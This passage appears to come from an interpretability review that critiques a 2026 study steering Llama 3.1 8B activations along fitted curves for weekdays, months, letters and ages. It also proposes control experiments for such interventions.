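Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, used last-token activations from layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, closer to the output. They averaged the activations by correct answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both contributed to the average for Wednesday. They fitted a smooth curve through these averages, then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

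Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. The team also measured how far the output probabilities strayed from those the model produces without intervention, where a lower number means a more natural output.

| Task | Order | Along the curve | Straight line | Ratio |
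|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | Cyclic | 0.34 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| Months | Cyclic | 0.36 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Letters | Open | 2.42 | 6.95 | 2.9 |
| Ages | Open | 5.21 | 13.49 | 2.6 |

The advantage is about as large for letters and ages as for weekdays and months, so it isn't evidence of a cycle. It may not even require the items to have a natural order, because the curve passes exactly through every centroid. A path along it from Monday to Thursday has to pass through Tuesday and Wednesday, just as a curve fitted through apple, river and chair would have produced "river" on the way from apple to chair.

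Steering along the curve changed only 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, whereas steering in a straight line replaced the whole activation. Losing the information outside those components may have caused some of the unnatural output from straight-line steering. A fairer comparison would keep both paths within the same 64 components.

Wurgaft and colleagues ran a second test without imposing the curve on the activations. They chose a path through natural outputs, searched for activations that would produce it, and checked whether those activations followed the fitted curve. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the weekday paths scored 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight lines. But an unordered category could also pass this test, because the chosen outputs again passed through the intermediate days, and activations that produce "Tuesday" are likely to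 lie near Tuesday's centroid.

The layer also matters. At layer 28 of 32, the last token's activation already largely determines the next word, which may be why the output changed smoothly there. The output changed in steps when Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2. They found the same seven-part pattern of sensitivity with Wurgaft and colleagues' arithmetic prompts, though its strength varied, so the wording alone doesn't explain the difference. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the output directly rather than an intermediate quantity the model uses to reach it.

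### Controls for an intervention

An edit to a circle can change the answer for reasons unrelated to the circle. Four comparisons cover the main ones.

| Control | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|
| A random direction of equal size | Any disturbance this large would change the answer |
| The matching plane of an unordered category | Any plane that separates the members would work |
| A straight path between the same two members | The endpoints explain the effect, whatever lies between them |
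| A non-cyclic task | The edit affects something more general than the cycle |

A push in a random direction is a weak control because, in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space, typically only about 4% of its length lies in the six dimensions that separate the weekdays. A second control, using a random direction from within those six dimensions, would show whether the ring matters more than other differences between the days.

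The unordered category and the weekdays need a shared task, because calendar arithmetic doesn't apply to languages. Repetition would work, as in "The meeting is on Monday. The meeting is on" and "The guide speaks French. The guide speaks". The researcher would fit a plane to seven languages in alphabetical order, move French to Russian's position, and replace the activation outside the plane with its average. They would then do the same with the weekdays. If both edits change the repeated word equally well, a plane can carry a member's identity whether or not the category has an order. A plane fitted to the weekdays in scrambled order is also a useful control, because it can be tested on the original calendar questions.

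A test that compares a straight path with a path along the circle should use two members of the cycle that are far apart. On a regular ring of seven days, the midpoint of the straight line between neighbouring days is still 90% of the way from the centre to the ring, so the line and the curve are nearly the same. For days three apart, the midpoint is only 22% of the way, and the two paths lead to different predictions. Both paths should change the same components of the activation.

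Non-cyclic tasks can reveal two problems. Prompts unrelated to the calendar show whether the edit damages the model in general. Fadnavis and colleagues found that removing their four directions lowered accuracy 12.6 times as much on date questions as on 240 other prompts, so the damage was mostly specific to dates. Tasks that need the same kind of calculation without a cycle show whether the mechanism is specific to cycles. In Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary addition used the same neurons as month calculations.
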